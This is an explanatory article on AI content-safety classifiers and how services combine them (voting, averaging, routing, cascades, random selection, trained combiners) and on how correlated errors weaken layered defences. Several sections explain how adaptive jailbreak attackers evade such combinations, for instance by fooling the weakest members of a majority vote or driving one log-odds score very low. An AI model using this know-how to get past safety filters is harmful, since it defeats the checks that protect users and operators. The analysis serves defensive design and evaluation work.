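# Ensembles and mixtures of experts for content safety classification

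## Safety classifiers and the ways of putting several together

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads text and labels it harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that run chatbots and other AI services use one alongside the language model that answers users, and they block or deliver each message according to its label. Single classifiers make many mistakes, and different classifiers make different ones, so many services use several. They combine the classifiers' labels, divide the work by subject, run the classifiers in sequence, or pick one for each message. Each design has advantages, but also weaknesses that an attacker can target. The main open question is whether a service that picks its classifier by weight or at random is harder to exploit than one that follows a fixed rule.

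### What a single classifier does

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis made with the chipmaker Nvidia, describes two places to put a classifier. An input guard checks the user's prompt. If it labels the prompt harmful, the service typically sends a standard refusal and the main model never answers. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it and catches harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. This adds delay, because the service may have to hold the answer back until the check finishes.

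A safety policy lists categories of content to block, such as violence, self-harm or fraud, and usually makes exceptions for news, fiction and education. Some classifiers learn their categories in training. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the operator's written policy as input. Because policies differ, two services can label the same sentence differently, and each label can be correct under that service's policy.

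Most classifiers compute a score first. Call it s(x) for an input x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the service block x whenever s(x) is above a threshold τ. Two kinds of error follow, which Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write as conditional probabilities:

- miss rate = P(the service lets x through, given that x is harmful)
- false-flag rate = P(the service blocks x, given that x is harmless)

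Lowering the threshold τ catches more harm but blocks more innocent users. Kuamr and colleagues, whose company sells guardrails, propose that no guardrail can reduce misses without making the system less useful or less convenient. For one classifier with a movable threshold, this follows almost by arithmetic. It does not hold between classifiers, because some are better than others. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators, and Gemma-2-9B made fewer errors of both kinds than Mistral-7B. Some models leaned heavily towards one kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

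Researchers usually set the threshold at 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also uses this value, but acknowledges that the best threshold depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless traffic, which an operator often does not know. The score is also not a reliable probability. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, and rescaling their scores with a single number per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict.

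Whether borderline content counts as safe or unsafe can greatly change a classifier's measured performance. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) scored one version with that label counted first as harmless, then as harmful. The share of harmful samples it caught rose from 47% to 84%, but the false-flag rate, calculated from the paper's counts, also rose, from 7% to about 46%.

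### How much current guard models differ

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. It reports F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful items flagged (recall); 100 is perfect. Scores on prompts ranged from 39.9 for the first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, to 91.2 for PolyGuard-8B, from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2. Size mattered less than one might expect. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.5, compared with 88.4 for the version with 8 billion. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 tended towards false flags, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard tended towards misses.

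PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. These rates are similar, but real traffic is mostly harmless. In ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot, about 7% are toxic. If PolyGuard's error rates held on 1,000 such prompts, it would catch about 63 of the 70 harmful ones and flag about 85 of the 930 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

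Rankings like this one change from one test set to another. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 samples and found that they caught from 16% to 84% of the harmful ones. gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 87 on the TRACE prompts, caught only 25%. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma missed 55% of the harmful samples and had the highest precision of the 14, the opposite of ShieldGemma's tendency in TRACE. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, the same version blocked over 98% of harmful queries and just 1.3% of harmless ones, while a small Llama Guard blocked about as many harmful queries but 6.4% of harmless ones.

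A mismatch of policies is part of the explanation. About 85% of the samples that Harsh and colleagues used come from a collection of toxic and near-toxic sentences, with labels from an automatic toxicity score. ShieldGemma caught 96% of their self-harm samples but only 14% of the profanity, which is not one of its categories. However, it also caught only 17% of the harassment, which is one of its categories, so the mismatch cannot be the full explanation.

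### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model or its safeguards allow something they should refuse. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards and obtain harmful content. This differs from a classifier's miss rate because a jailbreak that gets past an input guard still fails if the main model refuses or an output guard blocks the answer.

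TRACE tests every guard model on the same fixed set of prompts, and nobody rewrites a prompt after a model has caught it. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the results are a poor guide to how a model would perform against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or can probe it, adjusts after each refusal, and may need only one success.

### Five arrangements

A chat service might have three classifiers. A is small and cheap to run, B is large and general, and C specialises in banking and medicine. A user asks in banking jargon for help committing fraud, and only C would recognise the request as harmful.

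With **pooled verdicts**, all three classifiers read the message and a rule combines their verdicts. Under the any-flag rule, any member can block a request, so C's flag stops it. Under a majority rule, two members must flag the request to block it, and only C does, so it goes through. The service can also average the three scores and compare the result with a threshold, but then an overconfident member has too much influence on the result. Researchers also pool verdicts to label data. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept a training example only if at least two of three language models put it in the same category of harm.

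**Routing to specialists** puts a router in front of the classifiers. The router reads the message and sends it only to the classifiers it selects, which can then block it. In the example, the outcome depends on whether the router recognises a banking question and picks C. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a null route, which the router chooses when it decides that an input needs no specialist. The system then treats the input as safe. This router can therefore let any message through without a specialist checking it, although it cannot block one itself.

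In a **stack**, the members run in sequence and each can block a message on its own. If they all read the same text, the verdict is the same as under the any-flag rule, and running them in sequence only saves the later members' work on messages that an earlier one has blocked. Usually, though, the members read different things. An input guard and an output guard form a stack of two, and the main model's tendency to refuse adds a safeguard between them.

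An **escalation cascade** also runs classifiers one after another, but unlike in a stack, a flag from the first classifier only sends the message on for a second check. A reads every message and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides. Any message A clears goes straight to the main model. A does not flag the fraud request, so putting C second would not help, because C would never receive it. Designers can reduce such misses by setting A's threshold low. This produces more false flags, but a message is refused only if the stronger classifier flags it too.

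Under **random selection**, the service draws one member for each message and uses that member's verdict. With equal chances, C judges the fraud request one time in three, and otherwise the request gets through. The chances can also follow learned weights. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) run every member and then draw the verdict that counts, with odds that depend on each member's past record. If C had a weight of one tenth, the request would get through nine times in ten. A service can also skip the draw and always use the member with the largest weight, but then the choice is a fixed rule again until the weights change.

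### Three meanings of "mixture of experts"

Research on these systems borrows freely from the phrase "mixture of experts", which means at least three things.

The oldest meaning of "mixture of experts" comes from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). In that system, separate networks, the experts, each learn to handle a subset of the cases, and another network, the gate, selects which experts to use for each case. On a task of telling vowels apart, the training procedure found the subsets itself, and a very simple network could solve each one. The reason for using separate networks, according to *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), is that a single network that learns several distinct subtasks suffers interference between them, so it learns slowly and generalises badly.

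In symbols, a gated system with experts f₁, …, fₙ can produce

y(x) = g₁(x)f₁(x) + … + gₙ(x)fₙ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives expert i on the input x. An ordinary average has constants in place of the gᵢ(x). University of Toronto lecture notes introduce the method with exactly this contrast, asking whether a look at the particular case can improve on an average that ignores it.

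Engineers later built mixtures of experts into single language models. In a sparse mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of many small sub-networks, which keeps the computation per token low even when the model is very large. Engineers don't assign subjects to these sub-networks. None of them could label a message alone, so a guard model that contains such layers is still one classifier.

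The third meaning is looser and covers any set of complete guard models combined by a router or a system of weights. AEGIS uses "experts" in this way. It weights each classifier by its record, regardless of what the current message is about, so it has no gate in the 1991 sense. Routing to specialists is much closer to the design of Jacobs and colleagues, since the content of the message determines which classifiers judge it, although the designers may define the subjects by hand and train each specialist separately. Pooling with fixed weights is the ordinary average that the gate was meant to improve on. Stacks don't draw on any of the three meanings. Cascades are slightly closer to a mixture of experts, because the input determines how much scrutiny it gets. None of the five arrangements depends on sparse layers.

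### Two claims for using several classifiers

Designers give two reasons for using several classifiers instead of one, and Ghosh and colleagues give both. The first is that several classifiers should catch kinds of harm that any one of them misses. The second is that a combined system should be harder to evade. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Tests of single models already give some support for combining classifiers to widen coverage. Hu found that dedicated guard models raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose ones, but that several miss more harm outside the categories their makers document. Choi and colleagues trained a guard for finance, medicine and law, where technical terms can hide harmful requests, and it beat the general-purpose WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers. They also wrote the test, which favours their model.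 Mo and colleagues argue more generally that different threats need different boundaries between harmful and harmless, which a single model struggles to learn together.

The results of Harsh and colleagues show a benefit and a drawback of combining classifiers. MD-Judge, one of their 14 models, caught 99% of the violent samples and 43% of the profanity. EthicalEye, a far smaller model, caught 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violence. Under the any-flag rule, the pair would cover both subjects well. But EthicalEye also flagged nearly half of the harmless samples, and the pair would flag all of those too. A fair test of coverage has to compare the combination with its best single member at the same false-flag rate.

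The claim that combining classifiers makes evasion harder concerns adaptive attackers, so no fixed test set can settle it. Evasion may be harder because a jailbreak has to get past several classifiers at once, or because the attacker cannot tell which classifier will judge it. Researchers first worked out the second idea for spam filters. Ghosh and colleagues assert that randomly changing their system's weights strengthens it against attackers who cannot identify the chosen classifier, but they leave attacks on the combined system to future work. A proper test would compare attack success rates when an attacker spends the same effort on the whole combination and on its best single member. Good coverage of subjects would not guarantee a good result, because classifiers that cover different subjects can all miss the same jailbreak.

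## Rules for combining verdicts, and what each costs

A service that pools classifiers needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one. For n members, let vᵢ(x) be 1 if member i flags the input x and 0 if it does not. Three common rules use only these verdicts:

- any-flag rule: block x if v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x) ≥ 1
- majority vote: block x if v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x) > n/2
- weighted vote: block x if w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) > θ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and θ is usually one half

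Two others use the scores sᵢ(x) behind the verdicts:

- averaged scores: block x if w₁s₁(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x) > τ, where a plain average gives every member the weight 1/n
- trained combiner: block x if h(s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)) > τ, where the designers fit the function h to labelled examples

### A worked example

Suppose three classifiers each catch 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. This last assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but real guard models often fail on the same inputs.

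This example has three members that err independently, each missing 10% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. The any-flag rule misses a harmful input only if all three members miss it, with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. But it clears a harmless input only if all three clear it, so it wrongly flags 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of them. A majority vote misses a harmful input when at least two members do, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Replacing 0.1 with 0.02 and 0.9 with 0.98 in that formula gives its false-flag rate, 0.12%.

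These are the expected counts for 1,000 harmful and one million harmless requests:

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 100 | 20,000 |
| Any-flag (one of three) | 1 | 58,808 |
| Majority (two of three) | 28 | 1,184 |
| Unanimity (three of three) | 271 | 8 |

The majority vote misses fewer harmful requests than the single classifier and flags fewer harmless ones. The any-flag rule catches 27 more harmful requests than the majority vote does, but it also flags 57,624 more harmless ones. Exactly one member flags each of these extra requests, and only about one in 2,100 of them is harmful. Among requests that exactly two members flag, about one in six is harmful.

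*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. The any-flag system in the example would flag over a hundred times as much. A stack of seven safeguards tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did even worse, refusing 83% of a set of harmless prompts.

On real traffic, too, extra flags are mostly false. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. A Gemma 3 model flagged 28.1% of the posts when its instructions included one kind of example and 55.1% when they included another. Across the models tested, almost all of the additional flags were false.

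A majority vote reduces errors only when each member is usually right, and increases them otherwise. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), language models that reviewed content alone wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average, while a majority vote of six flagged 21.6%. When the reviewers also saw a false claim from a peer, the average rate rose to 87.5% and the majority's to 100%. Misses can increase in the same way. If a jailbreak gets past each of three independent members 60% of the time, it gets past a majority vote 65% of the time and the any-flag rule 22% of the time.

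### Comparing at the same false-flag rate

The table's drop in misses from 100 to 1 overstates the benefit of the any-flag rule, because the rule flags 5.9% of harmless requests while the single classifier flags only 2%. For a fair comparison, the operator would first lower the single classifier's threshold until it also flagged 5.9%, which would reduce its misses too.

How much the single classifier gains depends on how its scores are distributed. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow two normal curves of equal width, a classifier with the example's error rates would miss about 38 harmful requests in 1,000 at a false-flag rate of 5.9%, compared with 1 for the any-flag rule. Comparing at equal false-flag rates therefore shrinks the any-flag rule's advantage, but it increases the majority vote's. To get down to 0.12% false flags, the single classifier would have to raise its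 threshold until it missed about 384 harmful requests in 1,000, compared with the majority vote's 28.

Both advantages depend on the independence assumption. Three identical copies of one classifier would give the same verdicts as one copy under either rule, while using three times the computation. Real combinations fall between independent and identical classifiers, so an operator has to measure the gain. To compare combinations fairly on a fixed set of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues first set every system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

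### Averaging the scores

Counting verdicts throws information away, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Suppose three members score an input 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and the threshold is 0.5. A majority vote lets the input through because only one member flags it, but the average is 0.60, which blocks it. According to *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018), the advantage of averaging for detecting hate speech is that a classifier's support for the right label counts even when the classifier chose another one. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites an older comparison of simple rules by Kittler and colleagues, in which adding up the scores, which is equivalent to averaging them, did best. Kittler and colleagues thought this was because errors in individual scores affect a sum less than they affect the other rules.

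That explanation fits guard models poorly, because their scores are often extreme and wrong. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. For several, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, most of the predictions they examined had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, but on one set of jailbreak prompts its calibration error was 34.9%, even though its F1 was 92.8. A model can therefore label most jailbreaks correctly and still give scores that are unsafe to average.

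Suppose that three members give a harmful input scores of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.5. Two members flag the input, but the first is so confident in its mistake that the average is only 0.44, and the service allows the input. The rescaling that Hu used can help. It divides a score's log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), by a constant, which pulls the score towards 0.5. No member's verdict changes, but the combined verdict can. Dividing the first member's log-odds by 3 raises its score to 0.21 and the average to just over 0.5, so the service blocks the input. An operator should therefore calibrate each member separately before averaging, ideally on data that includes jailbreaks.

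Averaging is impossible when a member does not provide a score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared guardrail products by their verdicts alone because many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not expose scores. An operator who combines such services has to count their verdicts instead.

Anthropic's production system does average, but it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. One member is a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The other is a separate language model trained as a classifier. For the exchanges that both members score, the combined score is

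z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

In the tests on fixed jailbreaks, combining a probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone at the same refusal rate. Combining two separate classifiers helped much less. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same test data they reported results on, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well.

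### Trained combiners

A designer can avoid choosing weights by hand by collecting labelled examples, running every member on them, and fitting a function that predicts the label from the members' outputs. Logistic regression, a simple choice, computes a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant and converts the result into a probability.

When the members provide only verdicts, there is a known best answer. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, looked for the rule that catches the most positives (here, harmful inputs) within a given limit on false flags. Their method has three steps:

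1. List every possible pattern of verdicts, y. Three members have eight, from "nobody flags" to "all flag".
2. For each pattern, compute the likelihood ratio ℓ(y) = P(y, given that the input is harmful) / P(y, given that it is harmless).
3. Block the patterns with the highest ratios first, and continue down the list until the limit on false flags is reached. If blocking the next pattern in full would exceed the limit, block a random share of the inputs that show it.

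By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that uses the same verdicts catches more harm within the same limit. The method does not assume that the members are independent.

In the worked example, the ratio is about 0.001 for no flags, 0.47 for one, 207 for two and 91,000 for three. The best way to rank inputs is by their number of flags, so the any-flag rule, the majority vote and unanimity are each optimal at their own false-flag rates, and no trained combiner could improve on them. This changes when members are correlated or differ in quality. Barreno and colleagues construct a case in which the first member flags 70% of harmful inputs and 20% of harmless ones, while the second is almost useless, flagging 42.5% and 40%. The ratio is 3.75 when only the first member flags an input and 3.25 when both do. Once the first member has flagged an input, a flag from the second is therefore slight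 evidence that the input is harmless. The strictest useful rule blocks only inputs that the first member flags and the second clears, and a vote with positive weights cannot express that rule.

This method needs a lot of labelled data because the number of patterns doubles with each member. Ten members have 1,024 patterns, many of which will hardly ever occur in a labelled sample. Barreno and colleagues tested their method with five classifiers on four standard datasets, three of them medical and none involving an attacker. A trained combiner's ratios describe the inputs it was fitted on, and an adaptive attacker can produce patterns that were rare in that sample or change what a common pattern means. If two members reliably flagged the old jailbreaks and a third did not, the combiner will ignore the third, even if it is the only one that catches the new jailbreaks.

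### What an attacker has to defeat

Under the any-flag rule, an attacker has to get a single input past every member. Under a majority vote among three members, the attacker only has to get past two, and can choose the weakest two. In general, if it takes k flags out of n to block an input, the attacker has to get past n − k + 1 members. Raising k therefore reduces false flags but makes the ensemble easier to evade.

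In a weighted vote, neither the number of members nor their weights directly show how much influence each member has. With θ at one half and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first member decides every case, because its flag alone blocks the input and flags from the other two add up to only 0.4. The operator pays to run three classifiers and gets the same verdicts the first would give alone. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, any two members exceed one half, so the rule is an ordinary majority vote and the member with a weight of 0.02 has as much influence as the others. To see how much protection a weighted vote offers, one has to list the sets of members that can block an input together.

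The operator can easily repair the first of these systems by lowering θ to 0.3. The other two members can then block an input together, so the attacker has to fool the first member and at least one of the others. The lower threshold also adds false flags on harmless inputs that the other two members both flag.

An attacker can defeat averaging by lowering every score a little or one score a lot, as long as the average falls below the threshold, so there is no fixed number of members to fool. Averaging probabilities limits how far one member can lower the result. If one of three scores falls to zero and the threshold is 0.5, the input is still blocked as long as the other two average more than 0.75. Averaging log-odds has no such limit. Suppose two members have log-odds of +2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and the third has −5, a probability of about 0.007. The average of the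 log-odds is negative, so the input passes, whereas the average of the probabilities is 0.59, which would block it.

### When the average is worse than either member

One might expect an average of two classifiers to be at least as robust as the weaker one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a small counterexample. Inputs are points (a, b) in a plane, and there are two linear classifiers. In the terms used here, each flags a point as harmful when its score is zero or more:

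- score of the first: a + b
- score of the second: a − b

Every input is at either P = (−1, 2) or Q = (−1, −2), and both are harmful. The attacker can move a point in any direction by less than 1/√2 (about 0.71).

The first classifier gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of −3, so it catches P and misses Q. P lies exactly 1/√2 from the classifier's boundary, so the attacker cannot quite push it across. The second classifier does the reverse. If a share p of the inputs lies at P, the first classifier fails on a share 1 − p and the second on a share p. The average of the two scores is a, which is −1 at both points, so the averaged classifier misses every input.

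The boundaries of the two classifiers are the diagonals through the origin, and the boundary of the average is the vertical axis, halfway between them. Only one classifier flags each of the two wedges to the left of that axis, the upper one containing P and the lower one containing Q. Inside each wedge, the classifier that is right is close to its boundary, while the other is far on the wrong side of its own. The large wrong score outweighs the small correct one, so the average flags neither wedge. Converting the scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function does not help, because they become 0.73 and 0.05, which average 0.39, still below 0.5.

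The any-flag rule would catch both points, whatever the attacker did within the permitted distance, so the members contain all the information needed and averaging loses it. The averaged classifier also fails before the attacker moves anything, so the example is as much about coverage as about attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag use it to show that averaging has no worst-case guarantee, whereas choosing a member at random is never less robust than the worst member. They add that this does not make averaging inherently more vulnerable. But averaging fails here because a confident wrong score outweighs a less confident correct one, which is plausible with specialists because they may be confidently wrong outside their own subjects.

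### Combining categories by logical rules

The combining rules so far treat members as interchangeable apart from their weights. A designer often also knows how categories of harm relate to each other and to the overall verdict. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) describes a combiner that uses this knowledge. Existing guard models supply a probability for each category of harm and one for "unsafe" overall, and two kinds of rule connect them. Direct rules lead from a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and indirect rules lead from one category to another ("self-harm instructions imply self-harm"). Each rule j has a weight wⱼ.

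The system considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and the verdict. Each combination μ is called a possible world, and its value is

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(sum of wⱼ over the rules that μ satisfies).

The first factor is the probability of the world according to the guard models, if their outputs were independent. The second is larger for worlds that satisfy the rules. The final probability that the input is unsafe is the total value of the worlds in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all worlds.

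A case with one category and one rule shows the effect. Suppose that the guard models give self-harm a probability of 0.8 but "unsafe" only 0.4, and that the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 2. Of the four possible worlds, only one breaks the rule, the one with self-harm but without "unsafe". Its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other three, with a combined probability of 0.52, have their values multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39. The result is

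0.4 × 7.39 / (0.52 × 7.39 + 0.48) ≈ 0.68,

so an input that would have passed at a threshold of 0.5 is now blocked. If the self-harm probability were 0.1, the result would be 0.42, hardly different from the original 0.4. In Kang and Li's own illustration, which has more categories and rules, the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.63.

The weights can be learned from labelled or simulated data. To simulate data, the program draws random category scores, discards those that contradict the indirect rules, and labels an example unsafe if any category score exceeds 0.5, so the combiner in effect learns from an any-flag rule. Kang and Li found that simulated data worked about as well as real data on the two datasets where they compared them.

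The full calculation doubles in size with every category. A second version groups related categories and processes one group at a time. With twelve categories in three groups of four, the number of combinations falls from about 4,096 to 48. This version performed almost as well in 6% of the reasoning time. The designers still must write the rules by hand, but they can add a category by supplying a classifier for it and editing the rules, without retraining the rest.

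Kang and Li also ran the same guard models with a plain maximum, an any-flag rule that blocks an input if its highest category score exceeds the threshold. Averaged over six datasets, the logical rules raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.816 to 0.869. This is reasonable evidence that the rules help, because the measure covers all thresholds. The logical rules also caught more jailbreaks than the maximum did, but this evidence is weaker because the test used only harmful prompts and a fixed threshold of 0.5. Direct rules with positive weights can raise the "unsafe" probability above the guard models' own estimate but never lower it, so the system may also flag more harmless inputs at that threshold, which this test could not detect.

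## Whether classifiers in a stack fail on different inputs

Much of the gain in the worked example of three classifiers came from assuming that they err independently. Security engineers rely on a similar assumption when they recommend defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that a later one catches what an earlier one misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual arithmetic. If safety depends on one technique that fails one time in a hundred, the risk is one in a hundred. If several independent techniques all have to fail at once, the risk can drop to one in ten billion, which is what five techniques of that quality would give. But if all five fail on exactly the same inputs, the risk is still one in a hundred. The actual risk depends on the stack's diversity, the degree to which its members fail on different inputs.

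### The joint-failure identity

For two members that read the same input, an exact formula gives the effect of diversity. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both members would miss an input if their misses were independent. The second term is the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. A member that misses with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), counting a miss as 1 and anything else as 0. The formula holds for any two members.

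If two members each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the share that both miss is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second member nearly halves the misses and is often worth having, but an operator who assumed independence would let through more than five times as many harmful inputs as expected. Negative correlation is better than independence. In this example, the two members would never miss the same input if ρ were about −0.11.

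Correlations are harder to interpret when the members differ in quality. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two members with error rates of 10% and 5%. They fail together on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on at most 5%, when the weaker member shares every error of the better one. In that worst case the weaker member adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.69, because the errors of members with different error rates can't be perfectly correlated. The correlation can therefore be moderate even when the weaker member shares all of the better one's errors, so operators are better off looking at the joint miss rate.

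The same formula applies to false flags, but here correlation helps, so the ideal pair under the any-flag rule would miss different harmful inputs and wrongly flag the same harmless ones. Two members that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless inputs will together flag 3.96% of them if their false flags are independent, and 2.98% if the correlation is 0.5.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more members, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. If three members each miss 10% of harmful inputs and every pair has zero correlation, the share of harmful inputs that all three miss could be as low as 0% or as high as 1%. Full independence would give 0.1%. An operator of a three-member stack therefore has to count the inputs that all three miss.

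### Why independence is rare

Engineers first met this problem in ordinary software. An experiment by Knight and Leveson found that versions of a program written by separate teams did not fail independently, although some engineers had hoped they would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent repetition with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote to the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Those programs also shared many failures.

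Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the lessons of that research to systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses the attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for B. Suppose that on any particular attack the two detectors fail independently. Over all attacks, the probability that both miss is still

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A(x), θ_B(x)),

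where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates and the covariance is taken over the attacks that actually arrive. If attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and the detectors fail together more often than independence predicts. They need no common code or training data for this to happen. It is enough that some attacks are harder than others for both.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a stack has two classifiers, and that each misses 2% of the easy attacks, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 82% of the hard ones. Each classifier then misses 10% of attacks overall. Both miss the same attack in 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of cases, nearly seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.64. If a different tenth of the attacks is hard for each classifier, each still misses 10%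 overall, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.36%, which is lower than the 1% expected under independence.

The difference is much larger against an adaptive attacker. Once the attacker finds the hard tenth of inputs and sends nothing else, 67% of attempts get past the pair of classifiers that share a weakness. The complementary pair has no comparable weak spot, and even the attacker's best choice of inputs gets past it only 1.6% of the time. Because attackers choose which attacks to send, a joint miss rate measured on one mix of attacks may not hold for another.

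Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to pursue diversity. Designers can keep an ensemble's members separate, for example by running them on different machines, which at best makes their failures independent. They can force the members to differ by using different methods for the same job, which makes negatively correlated failures possible but doesn't ensure them. Or they can tailor the members, choosing each one for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. For guard models, buying a second classifier from another company is mostly separation, while adding a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations is forced diversity. Tailoring requires miss rates for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests often give only averages. Without the separate rates, a buyer can't tell whether the two best detectors make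 the best pair.

### Measures of diversity

Machine-learning researchers hoped to make such choices with a single number. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten candidate measures, including the correlation between errors and the "double fault", the share of inputs that both classifiers in a pair get wrong. In simulated groups of classifiers with equal accuracy and roughly equal pairwise dependence, every measure tracked the gain from majority voting closely, with rank correlations above 0.93.

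On real data, measures of diversity among classifiers were mostly poor predictors of how well a group performed. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. No measure had a rank correlation above 0.47 with the gain over the best single member, whichever way the members were combined, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value there. In further tests on a set of speech sounds, the closest relationship was between majority-vote accuracy and the double fault, which is the share of inputs that two classifiers both get wrong. The rank correlation was −0.43, −0.54 or −0.95, depending on how the groups were built.

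These doubts apply less to stacks than to votes. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's constructed examples, three members with a slight negative correlation between them are each right on 18 of 30 items, but a majority vote is right on only 17. At least one member is right on every item, so if the items were harmful inputs, the any-flag rule would catch all of them. For a stack of two members that read the same text, the double fault on harmful inputs (the share that both members miss) directly measures the stack's miss rate.

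Measures based on disagreement are less useful because they also depend on accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows this with an exact relation: the average error rate of two members equals their double fault plus half the rate at which exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose there are two pairs of classifiers, and in each pair exactly one member is wrong on 12% of harmful inputs. If members miss 10% of harmful inputs on average in the first pair and 20% in the second, then both members miss 4% in the first pair and 14% in the second. The pairs are equally diverse as measured by disagreement, but the second lets through more than three times as much harmful content.

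### Correlated errors among language models

Most guard models are language models trained further for moderation, so they may inherit weaknesses that language models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

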